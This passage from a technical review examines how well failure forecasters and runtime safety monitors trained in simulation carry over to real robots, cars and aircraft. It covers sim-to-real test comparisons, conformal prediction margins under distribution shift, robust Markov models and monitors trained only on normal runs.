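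With so few runs, some of these differences could be due to chance. If the camera network were equally likely to fail at the bend in simulation and in reality, a split of 5 against 0 would occur less than 1% of the time. The corresponding probabilities are about 8% for the depth-sensor system's split of 4 against 0 and 10% for the unfamiliar room. The depth-sensor result has further support from another test, in which the real car was given exact obstacle positions and completed all eight runs. Its failures therefore came from sensing errors that the simulator didn't reproduce.

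Stocco and colleagues have a much larger sample of 642 laps, which form 321 pairs of one simulated and one real lap. They disturbed the camera images with noise, blur, artificial weather, changed brightness and lower resolution, each at five strengths, and drove one lap for each network and disturbance. They also used adversarial attacks, which are small patterns calculated to make a network steer the wrong way. They gave each lap a severity score, which was higher if the car failed to return to the track or failed early in the lap.

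| | Same severity | Worse in simulation | Worse on the real car |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disturbed images, 285 pairs | 165 (58%) | 44 (15%) | 76 (27%) |
| Adversarial attacks, 36 pairs | 20 (56%) | 16 (44%) | 0 |

A developer who compared only the overall failure rates would have missed these mismatches. With disturbed images, the car left the track in 69% of simulated laps and 72% of real ones, but the failures often occurred under different disturbances. When the researchers changed brightness, contrast or colour, 18 of 45 simulated laps succeeded, compared with 7 of 45 real ones. With lower resolution, real laps succeeded slightly more often than simulated ones.

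### A rover that failed more often than its simulation

In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) made a similar comparison with the LeoRover, a small wheeled robot. The robot follows a track marked with coloured tape, and a neural network sets its speed and direction from camera images. They searched for patches of noise that covered less than 10% of the image and would make the robot leave the track. They identified the parts of the image that most influenced the network and placed the patches mainly there.

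Their search produced 600 perturbations, each an arrangement of patches. The researchers picked 30 that had caused a failure in simulation and 30 that had not, and ran each one once on the real rover. They had simulated each perturbation twice, so comparing each real run with its two simulated runs gives 120 comparisons.

| | Real rover left the track | Real rover stayed on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
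| Failure in simulation | 58 | 3 |
| No failure in simulation | 28 | 31 |

In 58 of the 61 comparisons where the simulation showed a failure, the real machine also failed, a precision of 0.95. Recall was only 0.67, because simulation had shown 58 of the 86 real failures. The paper describes the other 28 as perturbations that appeared harmless in simulation, but they are simulator runs. Each perturbation had two runs, so the 28 represent between 14 and 28 different perturbations.

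A harmless result in simulation was weak evidence of safety. The real rover stayed on the track in 17 of its 60 runs (28%), and in only 53% of the runs that had been harmless in simulation.

#### How far the recall figure can be trusted

The simulated track was a large oval with long straights, while the real one was U-shaped with tighter turns. Sohail and colleagues chose different shapes to test whether their perturbations worked on more than one track, and they use the tighter turns to explain why the real rover failed earlier. The tighter turns may also explain many of the failures that simulation missed. The researchers also judged failure in simulation by the rover's distance from the centre of the track, but in reality by whether both front wheels had crossed the line and the camera had lost sight of it. The experiment therefore tests a move from an easy simulated track to a harder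 real one, and the simulator itself may be better than the figures suggest.

The recall also depends on how the researchers chose the 60 perturbations. Perturbations that caused failures in simulation also caused real failures 95% of the time, and the others caused real failures 47% of the time. Half of the 60 had caused failures in simulation. If the two rates stay the same when that share changes, the recall changes as follows.

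| Share that fail in simulation | Recall for real failures |
| --- | --- |
| 70% | 82% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 5% | 10% |

The first row is close to the full set of perturbations, since in a typical search 70% caused a failure in simulation. The last row is closer to everyday testing, where most simulated runs are uneventful. The 47% would surely be lower in everyday testing, because these perturbations came from a search for failures. But even a small real failure rate among a very large number of runs that were harmless in simulation can account for most of the real failures.

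#### Finding what simulation misses

Simulated failures are useful leads because engineers can check them on the real machine. But if the simulator wrongly predicts a success, engineers have no reason to investigate, so the error can remain hidden until the machine is in service.

Stocco and colleagues measured the network's uncertainty during each simulated lap to choose which simulated successes to check on the real car. They proposed a real test only if the uncertainty was above the median. Of 86 configurations that had succeeded in simulation, 25 failed on the real car.

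| Uncertainty in simulation | Configurations | Failed on the real car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above the median | 42 | 21 (50%) |
| Below the median | 44 | 4 (9%) |

The method halved the number of real tests and still found 21 of the 25 failures. The study reports 5% missed failures, but that is 4 out of all 86 configurations. The same four make up 19% of the 21 severe failures, in which the car didn't return to the track. The researchers also tried using the car's position in the lane as a guide, but it didn't work, so the result for uncertainty needs to be repeated on another track. That result does suggest that a simulated run can contain warning signs of a real failure even when the run ends safely, which is encouraging because forecasters learn from such signs.

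#### When a simulated success becomes a wrong label

A forecaster that learned the simulator's outcomes perfectly from the perturbation alone would miss the same third of real failures in the rover data that the simulator missed. A forecaster that also receives the rover's recent positions can do better, because it may recognise the drift that comes before a failure.

A simulated success where the real rover fails therefore harms the training data in one of two ways. In the milder case, the simulated rover never enters the situation that was dangerous for the real one, so its windows are labelled correctly but the data lack an example of that situation. In the worse case, both rovers have the same recent history, but only the real one later leaves the track. The label "safe" is then wrong for the real rover, and more simulated runs only make the forecaster more confident in that label.

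Even a small error of this kind can prevent an alarm. Suppose 2% of real runs with a certain history end in a violation, but none of the simulated ones do. An accurate 0.995-quantile would be above the limit and trigger an alarm, but a forecaster trained on the simulated runs would put it below the limit and give no warning.

Simulated failures can also be wrong labels, as with the camera network's five failures at the bend. It would be useful to repeat a sample of both simulated near misses and simulated failures in real tests, and correct any wrong labels. Mixed reality suits this because the car can drive into a virtual obstacle.

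### Forecasters on real machines

Direct tests of whether forecasters carry over to real machines are much harder to find than comparisons of simulated and real failures. Sharifi and colleagues scored their taxiing and lane-keeping forecasters only in simulation, and Lambertenghi and colleagues note that researchers have assessed many of the best monitors only in simulators. Simulated training dates back to at least 2019, when *Crash to Not Crash* described using a simulator to learn to identify dangerous vehicles. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025), a paper on crash prediction, cites it. Few studies were found in which researchers trained a forecaster on simulated runs and then tested it on a real machine, and all of them involve robots.

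#### Can the robot still stop safely?

A humanoid robot can't just cut its power in an emergency, because it would fall over. It needs a controller that brings it to a stable standing position, and this may fail if the robot is leaning over or has an arm close to an obstacle. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that continuously predicts whether an emergency stop would succeed if it began now. The robot can then stop before it reaches a position where an emergency stop would fail.

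They trained the monitor for a Unitree G1, which picks up an object from a conveyor cart, carries it to another place and puts it down:

1. They recorded the real robot during the task. An augmented-reality headset showed a virtual environment around it, so that a collision with a virtual object did no damage.
2. They loaded single moments from these recordings into a simulator and started an emergency stop from each.
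3. They labelled a moment unsafe if the simulated robot fell or hit something, and safe if it reached the standing position.
4. They trained a neural network to predict the label from the robot's state.
5. They looked for the kinds of moments on which the network made large errors, took more samples from similar parts of new recordings, and trained it again.

The starting positions come from the real robot, so they must be realistic, and only the few seconds of the stop are simulated. The simulator can also start from any recorded moment, whereas a physical robot would have to repeat the task up to that point every time.

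Sun and colleagues trained the monitor on 4,099 moments from 33 real recordings and tested it on five new ones. It recognised 94.1% of the unsafe moments and 70.0% of the safe ones. When they sampled the same 33 recordings evenly, they needed 6,820 moments, and the monitor recognised 93.3% of the unsafe moments and 77.3% of the safe ones. Their method needed 40% fewer simulated stops but raised more false alarms. If about 35% of the test moments were unsafe, as in the training data, roughly 37% of its alarms were false.

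These figures are limited evidence about physical stops, for which the paper reports no results. The labels in both the training and test sets came from simulated stops, so the 94.1% measures how often the monitor agrees with the simulator about real positions. If the simulated floor had the wrong friction, both sets of labels would be wrong in the same way, and the score would stay high.

Friction does matter for this robot. In a separate simulated test, the researchers increased friction without retraining the monitor. The share of unsafe moments that the monitor recognised fell from 88.8% to 74.7%, because the robot now tripped over its own feet when it braked. If a real floor had the same effect, the monitor would miss about 25% of unsafe moments instead of 11%.

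The paper also claims that the monitor can meet SIL 2, an industrial standard of reliability, because a stricter threshold lets it recognize more than 99% of unsafe moments. That figure comes from simulation, so it can't support a claim about how reliably a real robot will stop. At that threshold, the monitor also rejected 38% of the safe moments.

#### Tests with physical outcomes

Two studies of robot arms used real outcomes. *Failure Forecasting Boosts Robustness of Sim2Real Rhythmic Insertion Policies* (2025) describes an arm that fits a wrench onto a nut. During each attempt, a forecaster trained in simulation predicts whether the attempt will fail, so the arm can start again early. The researchers used the forecaster on a real arm without further training and ran 50 trials for each nut size and method. The arm succeeded in fewer steps with the forecaster than with a simple rule based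 on elapsed time.

This result shows that the forecasts were useful, which may matter more to an operator than a score. It doesn't give the share of failures that the forecaster predicted or the share of its alarms that were false. One version of the forecaster couldn't be used on the real arm because it read only the most recent part of an attempt, and the real arm's controller ran at a different frequency from the simulated one. A window of 30 readings, for instance, covers half a second at 60 readings per second but one and a half seconds at 20. Engineers can avoid this by defining the window in seconds and converting the data to the same rate.

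*SAFECAST* (2026) is the only one of these studies to compare simulated and real training data. It tested a failure detector for a robot arm controlled by a model that turns images and instructions into movements. It trained one version of the detector on simulated runs and calibrated it on real ones. On new real runs, this version reached an F1 score of 0.523, compared with 0.478 for a version that used only real data.

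The detector trained on simulated runs did better in this comparison, but both detectors were poor. A detector that raised an alarm in every run would also reach 0.523 if about 35% of the runs failed. The two detectors' ROC-AUC scores were 0.410 and 0.228, both below the 0.5 expected from chance. ROC-AUC is normally the probability that a failed run receives a higher risk score than a successful one. *PREFAIL* (2026) reports a precision of 0.995 for a forecaster of failed lifts that was trained and tested on simulated runs. The tasks differ, but the gap is a reason to be cautious about any score from simulation alone.

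| Study | Machine and task | Part of the training from simulation | Outcomes in the test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sun and colleagues | Humanoid carrying an object | Emergency stops | Simulated, from real positions | 94.1% of unsafe and 70.0% of safe moments recognised |
| *Failure Forecasting Boosts Robustness of Sim2Real Rhythmic Insertion Policies* | Arm fitting a wrench onto a nut | Whole runs | Real | Fewer steps to success than with a time rule |
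| *SAFECAST* | Arm following instructions | Whole runs, with real calibration | Real | F1 score of 0.523 |

#### From model cars to full-size vehicles

None of these tests used a full-size car or aircraft, and the comparisons of driving failures used a model car and a small rover on indoor tracks. But a driving policy trained in simulation can work on a full-size vehicle. Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Real-AD*, trained a policy in the CARLA simulator and ran it on a Ford van without any real training data. They converted the van's camera images into the kind of overhead map the policy had used in simulation, and converted the policy's outputs into commands for the van. The van followed another car, avoided an obstacle and responded to a stop sign.

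A forecaster could use the same conversion, but it would be harder to test than a policy, because the test requires violations and not just good driving by the van. Violations are far cheaper to cause with a model car. In the experiments by Stocco and colleagues, 72% of the real laps with disturbed images ended in a failure, and each test took about five minutes. At that rate, a team could collect 60 failures in around 83 laps, or seven hours. If a forecaster trained only on simulated laps predicted all 60 in time, the team could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of failures of this kind. The team would also need some ordinary laps to count false alarms, and a second forecaster trained on real laps for comparison.

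## What guarantees survive when deployment differs from simulation

Conformal prediction, a statistical method, uses a forecaster's past errors to set a safety margin and guarantees how often that margin will be large enough. The full guarantee holds only if past and future runs come from the same distribution. If the past runs are simulated and the future ones are real, a weaker guarantee still holds as long as engineers can limit how much the two distributions differ.

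### Turning past errors into a margin

Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, survey the method's uses in autonomous systems. For the taxiing forecaster, it could work as follows:

1. Set aside 1,000 simulated runs that the forecaster has not trained on.
2. For each run, find the worst error, which is the largest amount by which the true safety metric exceeded the forecast at any moment.
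3. Sort the 1,000 errors from smallest to largest.
4. For an allowed miss rate of 5%, take the 951st error as the margin.
5. Add this margin to every future forecast, and raise an alarm if the result is zero or more.

Suppose the 951st error is 0.6 metres. A forecast of −0.9 then becomes −0.3 and triggers no alarm, but a forecast of −0.4 becomes +0.2 and triggers one.

The choice of the 951st error follows from an argument about ranks. If a new run comes from the same source as the 1,000 old ones, its worst error is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined order. The probability that it is among the lowest 951 is 951/1,001, or just over 95%. In general, with K calibration runs and an allowed miss rate δ, engineers rank the errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position (K + 1) · (1 − δ), rounded up. Statisticians call the share of new runs that stay within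 the margin its coverage, a term that here does not refer to how many kinds of scenario the data include.

The argument works for any forecaster, even a bad one. A bad forecaster makes larger errors, so it gets a larger margin. The larger margin leads to more false alarms, which the guarantee doesn't limit.

The guarantee requires the calibration runs and the new run to be exchangeable: their joint probability must be the same in any order. Independent runs from one simulator meet this condition if their scenarios are drawn in the same way. Overlapping windows from one run do not, because their errors are too similar. Taking a single error from each run avoids this problem. Six taxi runs contain more than 1,000 windows, but for a prediction about a new run they count as about six samples, too few for a 5% miss rate.

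### What a shift costs

The guarantee weakens when real runs follow a different distribution from simulated ones. Let d be the total variation distance between the two distributions. If a run's worst error stays within the margin with probability at least 95% in simulation, it does so with probability at least 95% − d in operation. With d = 0.03, this probability could fall to 92%.

Engineers can compensate by calibrating more strictly. If they allow a miss rate of 2% in simulation, they use the 981st error, and the real coverage is at least 98% − 3% = 95%. The table shows the calibration needed to keep a 95% guarantee for different values of d. The margins are invented.

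| Shift d | Miss rate allowed in simulation | Error to use, out of 1,000 | Margin | Fewest calibration runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5% | 951st | 0.6 m | 19 |
| 0.01 | 4% | 961st | 0.7 m | 24 |
| 0.03 | 2% | 981st | 0.9 m | 49 |
| 0.04 | 1% | 991st | 1.3 m | 99 |
| 0.049 | 0.1% | 1,000th | 2.4 m | 999 |
| 0.05 or more | none | none | no finite margin | none |

At d = 0.05, one real run in 20 could be a kind that never occurs in the simulator. The forecaster's errors in those runs could be any size, so no number of simulated runs would give a safe margin. Values of d this large are easy to reach, since a simulator error of 0.001 per second can add up to a d of 0.18 over a 200-second taxi run.

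In practice the loss may be smaller, because the margin depends only on the forecaster's errors. The total variation between simulated and real errors is never larger than that between the runs themselves, and it can be much smaller if most of the differences, such as wrongly shaped clouds, don't affect the forecaster.

### Robust conformal prediction in experiments

*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) builds this correction into a monitor. STL stands for signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements with time limits, such as "stay above 60 feet for the next 105 seconds". The monitor predicts the system's path, calculates by how much that path meets the requirement, and subtracts a margin. If the result is positive, the system will meet the requirement with at least the chosen probability.

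The method measures the shift from simulation to operation with an f-divergence. For each possible run, let r be its probability in operation divided by its probability in simulation. The f-divergence is the average of f(r) over the simulated runs, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(r) = ½|r − 1| gives total variation. The method assumes that engineers know an upper limit on the divergence, and it uses that limit to calculate the stricter miss rate for calibration.

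Another choice, f(r) = r · ln r, gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which always allows a finite margin if there are enough calibration runs. For a 5% miss rate, a divergence of 0.1 requires about 370 runs and a divergence of 0.3 about 21,000. This choice avoids the limit at d = 0.05 only under a stronger assumption, that nothing happens in operation that is impossible in the simulator. Otherwise the divergence is infinite, as when puddles cause glare in operation but the simulator has no puddles.

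The 2023 study tested the method on two systems, with a target coverage of 80% for both:

- **An F-16 fighter that had to stay above 60 feet.** The researchers simulated one flight and added random noise to its height, with a standard deviation of 3 feet for calibration and 3.5 feet for "deployment". They estimated the shift at 0.142. Over 50 repetitions, the robust margin reached 80% coverage and the ordinary one did not.
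- **A Franka robot arm that had to show a box to a human inspector and then put it down.** Near the inspector, the box had to move slowly. In "deployment", the range of starting positions for the box moved by 1 centimetre in each of two directions. The estimated shift was 0.051 for the main version of the method.

Both deployments were simulations, so the experiments test whether the correction works for a known shift, not whether it corrects for the differences between a simulator and a real machine. The researchers also left out runs in which the arm failed to complete the placing task, so the results don't apply to those failures.

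Whether the guarantee survives also depends on the 80% target. For a 95% guarantee, which allows a 5% miss rate, the robot arm's estimated shift of 0.051 would be too large for any finite margin. Moving a box by a centimetre would be enough to lose that guarantee, at least when the shift is measured by total variation. Few differences between a simulated runway and a real one are likely to be that small.

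The study also has a version that shows which part of a requirement is at risk and when. An earlier method did this by dividing the allowed miss rate among all future time steps. With a miss rate of 20% and 13 steps, each step gets about 1.5%, so any shift above 0.015 rules out a finite margin. Zhao and colleagues instead scale the errors at each step to a comparable size and take the largest, which keeps the full 20% available. This version had more than 80% coverage on the robot arm despite an estimated shift of 0.076. However, its margins are more conservative, and on the F-16 they reached the target even without the correction for shift.

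*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to groups of machines and to requirements on how they are arranged in space, such as a limit on the time a message takes to cross a swarm of drones. One shift it considers is a drone that deliberately departs from the normal control strategy. It relies on the same assumption about the f-divergence, and its evidence has the same main limitation, because the researchers validated the method in a drone-swarm simulator.

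### Where the size of the shift comes from

The main objection to robust conformal prediction is that engineers have to know the size of the shift, which they can't learn from the simulator alone. For the robot arm, the 2023 study estimated the shift from 800 simulated runs and 800 real ones. A team with 800 real runs could calibrate the forecaster directly on them and wouldn't need the correction.

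Supporting even a modest claim about d takes many real runs. Suppose 3% of real runs are of a kind the simulator never produces. The probability that n real runs include no run of this kind is 0.97ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 99. A team therefore needs at least 99 real runs to support a claim that d is below 0.03, and more if the difference is harder to detect than an entirely new kind of run.

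Engineers can choose a value for d instead of measuring it. Zhao and colleagues (2025) write that the limit is often not known exactly in practice and serves as a parameter for making the monitor more robust. A sensitivity analysis can then calculate the margin for a range of shifts. In the invented example above, a margin of 0.9 metres protects against a shift of 0.03, and one of 1.3 metres against 0.04. An operator who can accept alarms whenever the forecast distance exceeds 3.7 metres can therefore have protection up to 0.04. This analysis is useful for comparing two forecasters, but it doesn't show that the real shift is below 0.04.

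#### Recalibrating on a few real runs

When real runs are available, it is better to train the forecaster in simulation and calculate the margin from the real runs. If conditions stay the same, those runs are exchangeable with future ones, so the simulator's errors don't affect the guarantee, though they can still make the forecasts worse and the margin larger.

A 5% miss rate requires at least 19 real runs. With 19 runs, the formula gives position 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the margin is the largest of the 19 errors. With 18 runs, it gives 19 × 0.95 = 18.05, which rounds up to position 19, but there are only 18 errors. A 1% miss rate requires at least 99 runs, and a 0.5% miss rate requires at least 199. None of these runs has to contain a violation, because the forecaster also makes errors in ordinary runs.

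With 19 runs, the 95% guarantee holds only on average over many teams that each collect their own 19. Lindemann and colleagues explain that each team's coverage follows a beta distribution, which narrows as the number of runs grows. One team in 20 would have coverage below about 85% with 19 runs, and below about 94% with 1,000. A team that wants to be 95% confident of at least 95% coverage needs 59 real runs and has to use the largest error among them, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. Those runs take only about three hours of taxiing, so recalibration seems well worthwhile for any aircraft already making test runs.

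The survey also describes two methods for particular kinds of shift. One of them, weighted conformal prediction, applies importance weights to the calibration runs. It is suitable when only the mix of conditions changes, such as the share of foggy runs, but it can't correct for a simulator whose fog affects the camera differently from real fog.

Adaptive conformal prediction adds a margin to each forecast and, during operation, adjusts the miss rate used to set that margin. Suppose the target miss rate is 5% and the learning rate is 0.01. Each time the true value exceeds the forecast plus the margin, the adjusted miss rate falls by 0.95 percentage points, which makes the margin larger. Otherwise, it rises by 0.05 points, so nineteen successes cancel one miss. This method needs no assumption about how deployment differs from simulation, but it guarantees only the long-run average miss rate.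 A forecaster could meet that average with thousands of successes while the system is on the centreline, then miss at every time step in the few seconds before a violation.

### Averages over different scenarios

All these guarantees are averages over scenarios as well. Suppose 95% of taxi runs take place on a dry runway, where the margin is large enough 99% of the time, and 5% on a wet one. The overall coverage is still 95% if the margin is large enough in only 19% of the wet runs:

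0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.19 = 0.95.

*Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for systems that can behave in several distinct ways, such as a car that may turn left, turn right or go straight. The researchers point out that accurate predictions for common behaviours can compensate for poor predictions for rare ones. Their monitor generates many possible futures, sorts them by behaviour and calibrates each group separately. The driver or control software gets one prediction for each possible direction, instead of a single range so wide that it includes both safe and dangerous outcomes.

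Engineers could calibrate separately for dry and wet runways in the same way, but each group then needs its own 19 runs. If 5% of runs are on a wet runway, engineers who wait for rain need about 380 real runs to collect 19 wet ones. The sorting also has to be reliable. Cairoli and colleagues warn that coverage can miss its target when a learned classifier assigns runs to the wrong groups. All their case studies used synthetic data.

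They also recalibrate when something new appears, such as a pedestrian. The monitor generates possible movements for that person and calculates new margins. According to the paper, this is fast enough for use on the road, but the new calibration data come from a learned model of pedestrians, so the guarantee depends on how closely that model matches the way real pedestrians move.

### A guarantee about violations

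A more serious weakness of averaging over all runs is that a safety forecaster can meet its guarantee while missing every violation. If one real run in 10,000 contains a violation, a forecaster with 95% coverage could miss all of these runs, because they could all fall within the 5% where the margin is allowed to be too small.

To limit the share of violations missed, engineers have to calibrate on violations alone. Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) do this in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* for test pilots, who fly demanding manoeuvres in aircraft whose exact behaviour is still uncertain. In their example, the pilot pushes the rudder one way for a second, then the other way for another second. The flight becomes unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g, half the acceleration due to gravity.

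The researchers simulated this manoeuvre with randomly chosen aircraft characteristics until they had 50 unsafe flights. For each one, they took the readings from 0.25 seconds before the aircraft reached the limit. A simple linear model uses the last three readings to predict the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead. The monitor then compares this prediction with the stored examples and scores it. The score is lower the closer the prediction is to an unsafe example and the farther it is from a safe one.

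For a 5% miss rate, the alarm threshold is the 49th of the 50 unsafe scores in ascending order. Any new prediction with a score at or below the threshold triggers an alarm. With 50 unsafe flights, the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee is 1/51, or about 2%.

Feldman and colleagues repeated the calibration with ten sets of 50 unsafe flights and tested the monitor on 500 more flights. The share of missed violations stayed below the guaranteed limit. A simpler monitor, which only compared predicted sideways acceleration with a calibrated threshold, raised fewer false alarms. This is encouraging for forecasters of a safety metric, which work in much the same way. The more complex score is meant for requirements that a computer can't easily check during flight.

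The 500 test flights came from the same simulated flight model as the calibration data. The guarantee assumes that the real aircraft is one more random draw from the range of characteristics in the simulator. If the aircraft lies outside that range, or the model leaves out something important, the guarantee no longer holds. The warning time is also only a quarter of a second, whereas Sharifi and colleagues allow 3 seconds for a person to take over a taxiing aircraft.

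Calibrating on violations makes the move to a real machine much harder. An ordinary guarantee needs 19 real runs of any kind, while a 5% limit on missed violations needs 19 real violations. These are easy to collect with model cars. At the failure rate of the laps with disturbed images, 19 failures would take about 27 laps, or a little over two hours. A developer can't collect that many with a full-size aircraft and has to rely on simulated violations. The relevant shift is then the difference between simulated and real violations, which could be very large. If half of all real violations come from glare and none of the simulated ones do, d is at least 0.5.

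### Carrying the uncertainty into the forecast

Conformal methods add one margin to a finished forecast. Another approach is to model the system with uncertain probabilities and calculate the risk using the worst values those probabilities could take. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, learn such models from simulation runs.

A Markov model divides the system's behaviour into states and gives the probability of moving from each state to every other. The states in this study are hidden, because the monitor receives only noisy observations of them. A robust model gives each probability as an interval instead of the single number used in an ordinary model.

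Suppose the state of a taxiing aircraft is "between 4 and 5 metres from the centreline", and the probability of crossing the limit in the next second is between 1% and 4%. If the aircraft otherwise stays in this state, the risk over three seconds is between 1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3% and 1 − 0.96³ ≈ 11.5%. A robust monitor uses the upper figure, so it would raise an alarm at a threshold of 5%. An ordinary model with a single estimate of 1.5% per second would calculate a risk of 4.4% and would not raise an alarm.

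Each interval starts out at almost 0% to 100% and narrows as data come in. If an interval has the weight of n earlier observations, and a transition occurs k times in N new visits to a state, each end of the interval moves to

(n · old value + k) / (n + N).

With n = 10 and a starting interval of 1% to 99%, observing 9 crossings in 90 visits narrows the interval to 9.1% to 18.9%. States that rarely occur in the simulations keep wide intervals, so the monitor is most cautious where it has the least data. The researchers also compared the highest and lowest possible risk for sample runs and simulated more runs where the gap was large. In one case, this produced an equally good monitor while exploring about two thirds as many states.

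Skurka and colleagues tested the monitors on models of an aircraft landing while vehicles cross the runway, of two robots, and of the board game snakes and ladders. Because they knew the true probabilities, they could compare each monitor with an ideal one. In a typical test with the two robots, an ordinary Markov model underestimated the risk for almost half of the runs, usually only slightly. The robust model almost always overestimated it. A conformal monitor was much less accurate, which they attribute to its being designed for systems without randomness.

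These results cover uncertainty from having too few simulation runs, but not errors in the simulator. With more runs, the intervals narrow around the simulator's probabilities, even if those are wrong. To protect against the reality gap, developers would have to keep the intervals wider than those calculated from the data, for example by adding 5 percentage points at each end. The calculated risk is never lower than the ideal monitor's as long as the real probabilities lie inside the intervals and the states are right. The amount to add is as hard to justify as a value of d, but developers can choose it separately for each part of the model. They could use wide intervals for the camera network's errors on a wet runway and narrow ones for the steering, whereas robust conformal prediction has a single limit for everything.

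The approach also requires a manageable list of states. When the researchers hid some of the relevant variables from the learner, the convergence guarantee no longer applied, and in the board game the robust monitor sometimes underestimated the risk. On an aircraft model with 10,760 states, every method gave results far from the ideal monitor's, and on one with 21,520 states the calculations did not finish within 12 hours. A camera network's errors can depend on light, surface markings and the aircraft's exact position, so a useful model of a real taxiing system could easily need even more states.

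## Other sources of training data: normal runs, real incidents and generated failures

Developers who distrust simulated failures can use other data. Normal runs are easy to record on the real machine, test drives and traffic produce some real incidents, and neural networks can now generate videos of failures that never happened.

### Normal runs only

The best-known monitor trained without failures is SelfOracle, which several later studies used for comparison. Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, built it as follows:

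1. They drove a simulated car by hand for ten laps on each of three tracks and recorded 124,638 camera images in normal conditions.
2. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it.
3. They calculated each image's reconstruction error, the average squared difference between its pixels and those of the reconstruction.
4. They fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive quantities, to these errors. If the error at each pixel is roughly normally distributed, the sum of the squares roughly follows such a curve.
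5. They set the alarm threshold at the value that a chosen share of normal images would exceed.
6. During a drive, SelfOracle averages the errors of the last few images and raises an alarm if the average is above the threshold.

In one example, the fitted curve had a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, so the average error was 15/392 ≈ 0.038. About 5% of this distribution lies above 0.056 and 1% above 0.065. Engineers can therefore choose a false-alarm rate for normal conditions without any examples of failures.

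The researchers tested SelfOracle in 72 simulations, with three driving networks, three tracks and eight conditions. One condition was normal, and the others added darkness, rain, snow or fog, alone or combined. An alarm counted as correct only if it came more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. The table gives the results for the version that predicted the most failures at the 5% setting.

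| False-alarm rate used to set the threshold | 5% | 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failures predicted | 77% | 56% |
| False alarms in normal conditions | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| False alarms in changed light or weather | 11.9% | 5.2% |
| Precision in changed light or weather | 28% | 32% |

In their introduction, the researchers quote the 77% with a false-alarm rate of 1%, but their detailed results report it at the 5% threshold. They also report that predictions stayed about as good up to 6 seconds ahead, but advise caution about this. The bad weather built up gradually over each lap, so an alarm long before a crash may show only that it was already raining hard.

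SelfOracle avoided failures in training, but its developers still needed a simulator to produce the 765 crashes and road departures in their dataset.

Another weakness, according to Grewal and colleagues, is that SelfOracle has no access to the network that drives the car and shares only training images with it. If the driving network has a fault that appears in sunshine on a familiar road, SelfOracle's autoencoder reconstructs the scene well and raises no alarm. The uncertainty measures that Grewal and colleagues took from inside the driving network detected 6% to 15% more failures than SelfOracle and ThirdEye.

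A warning about the weather can still prevent accidents. Hussain and colleagues built a similar monitor, DeepGuard, and connected it to automatic responses such as slowing down and emergency braking. These responses prevented 89% of the failures DeepGuard predicted.

#### Ten successful runs on a real robot

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a newer method that uses real runs and monitors robots that have learned a task by imitating people. It raises an alarm only if the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its planned actions are uncertain at the same time.

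FIPER measures unfamiliarity by comparing the outputs of two networks. The first has random weights that never change, and the second is trained to reproduce the first one's outputs on successful runs. Their outputs agree on familiar observations but tend to differ on new ones.

To measure uncertainty, FIPER samples many possible movements from the robot's control network for the same moment and sorts them into cells by where they would take the arm. It then calculates the entropy, which is low if the movements fall into a few cells. Suppose the network generates 32 movements, half passing an obstacle on the left and half on the right. The entropy is 1 bit if each half falls into one cell, and 5 bits if all 32 fall into different cells. The average distance between movements could be large in both cases, but only the second suggests that the robot has no clear plan.

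Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones. The real tasks were folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair under a table. For each real task, they used 10 successful runs to train the monitor and set its thresholds, and 20 runs to test it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures that raised an alarm and the share of successes that did not, so guessing scores 0.5.

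| Balanced accuracy | Rope | Chair | Average of all five tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfamiliar observations only | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Uncertain actions only | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Both together (FIPER) | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

These figures are rough because they come from 20 test runs. An accuracy of 0.85 on the rope task means about 17 correct answers out of 20, with a 95% confidence interval of 62% to 97%. Failures also influenced the monitor's settings, because the researchers chose the time window length and threshold type that worked best across the five tasks.

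FIPER's conformal guarantee applies only to false alarms on successful runs in the same conditions as the calibration runs. It doesn't cover the real test runs, because the researchers changed the conditions in every one. It also doesn't cover the type of threshold that gave the best results. With that threshold, FIPER caught 91% of failures across the five tasks but raised an alarm in 35% of successful runs.

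#### Unfamiliar does not mean unsafe

As with camera networks, familiarity is only a rough guide to whether a robot will succeed. Römer and colleagues also tested a version of FIPER that raised an alarm when either signal was high. With the same type of threshold, this version caught every failure, but it raised an alarm in 95% of successful runs.

A dangerous situation can also look familiar. In some of the rope tests, the researchers had twisted the rope around its own axis, which changed how it bent. The first images looked ordinary, and the problem appeared only when the robot put down one end and the rope sprang back. The twisting caused two of the ten rope failures.

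A forecaster trained on violations can learn which unfamiliar moments are dangerous and estimate how far the aircraft will be from the centreline in three seconds. A monitor trained only on normal runs can score how unfamiliar a moment is, but that score has no fixed relation to distance. Normal runs are therefore a poor substitute for simulated failures when training a forecaster to predict distances, but they are suitable for training a second monitor to detect conditions missing from the simulator.

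### Driver takeovers

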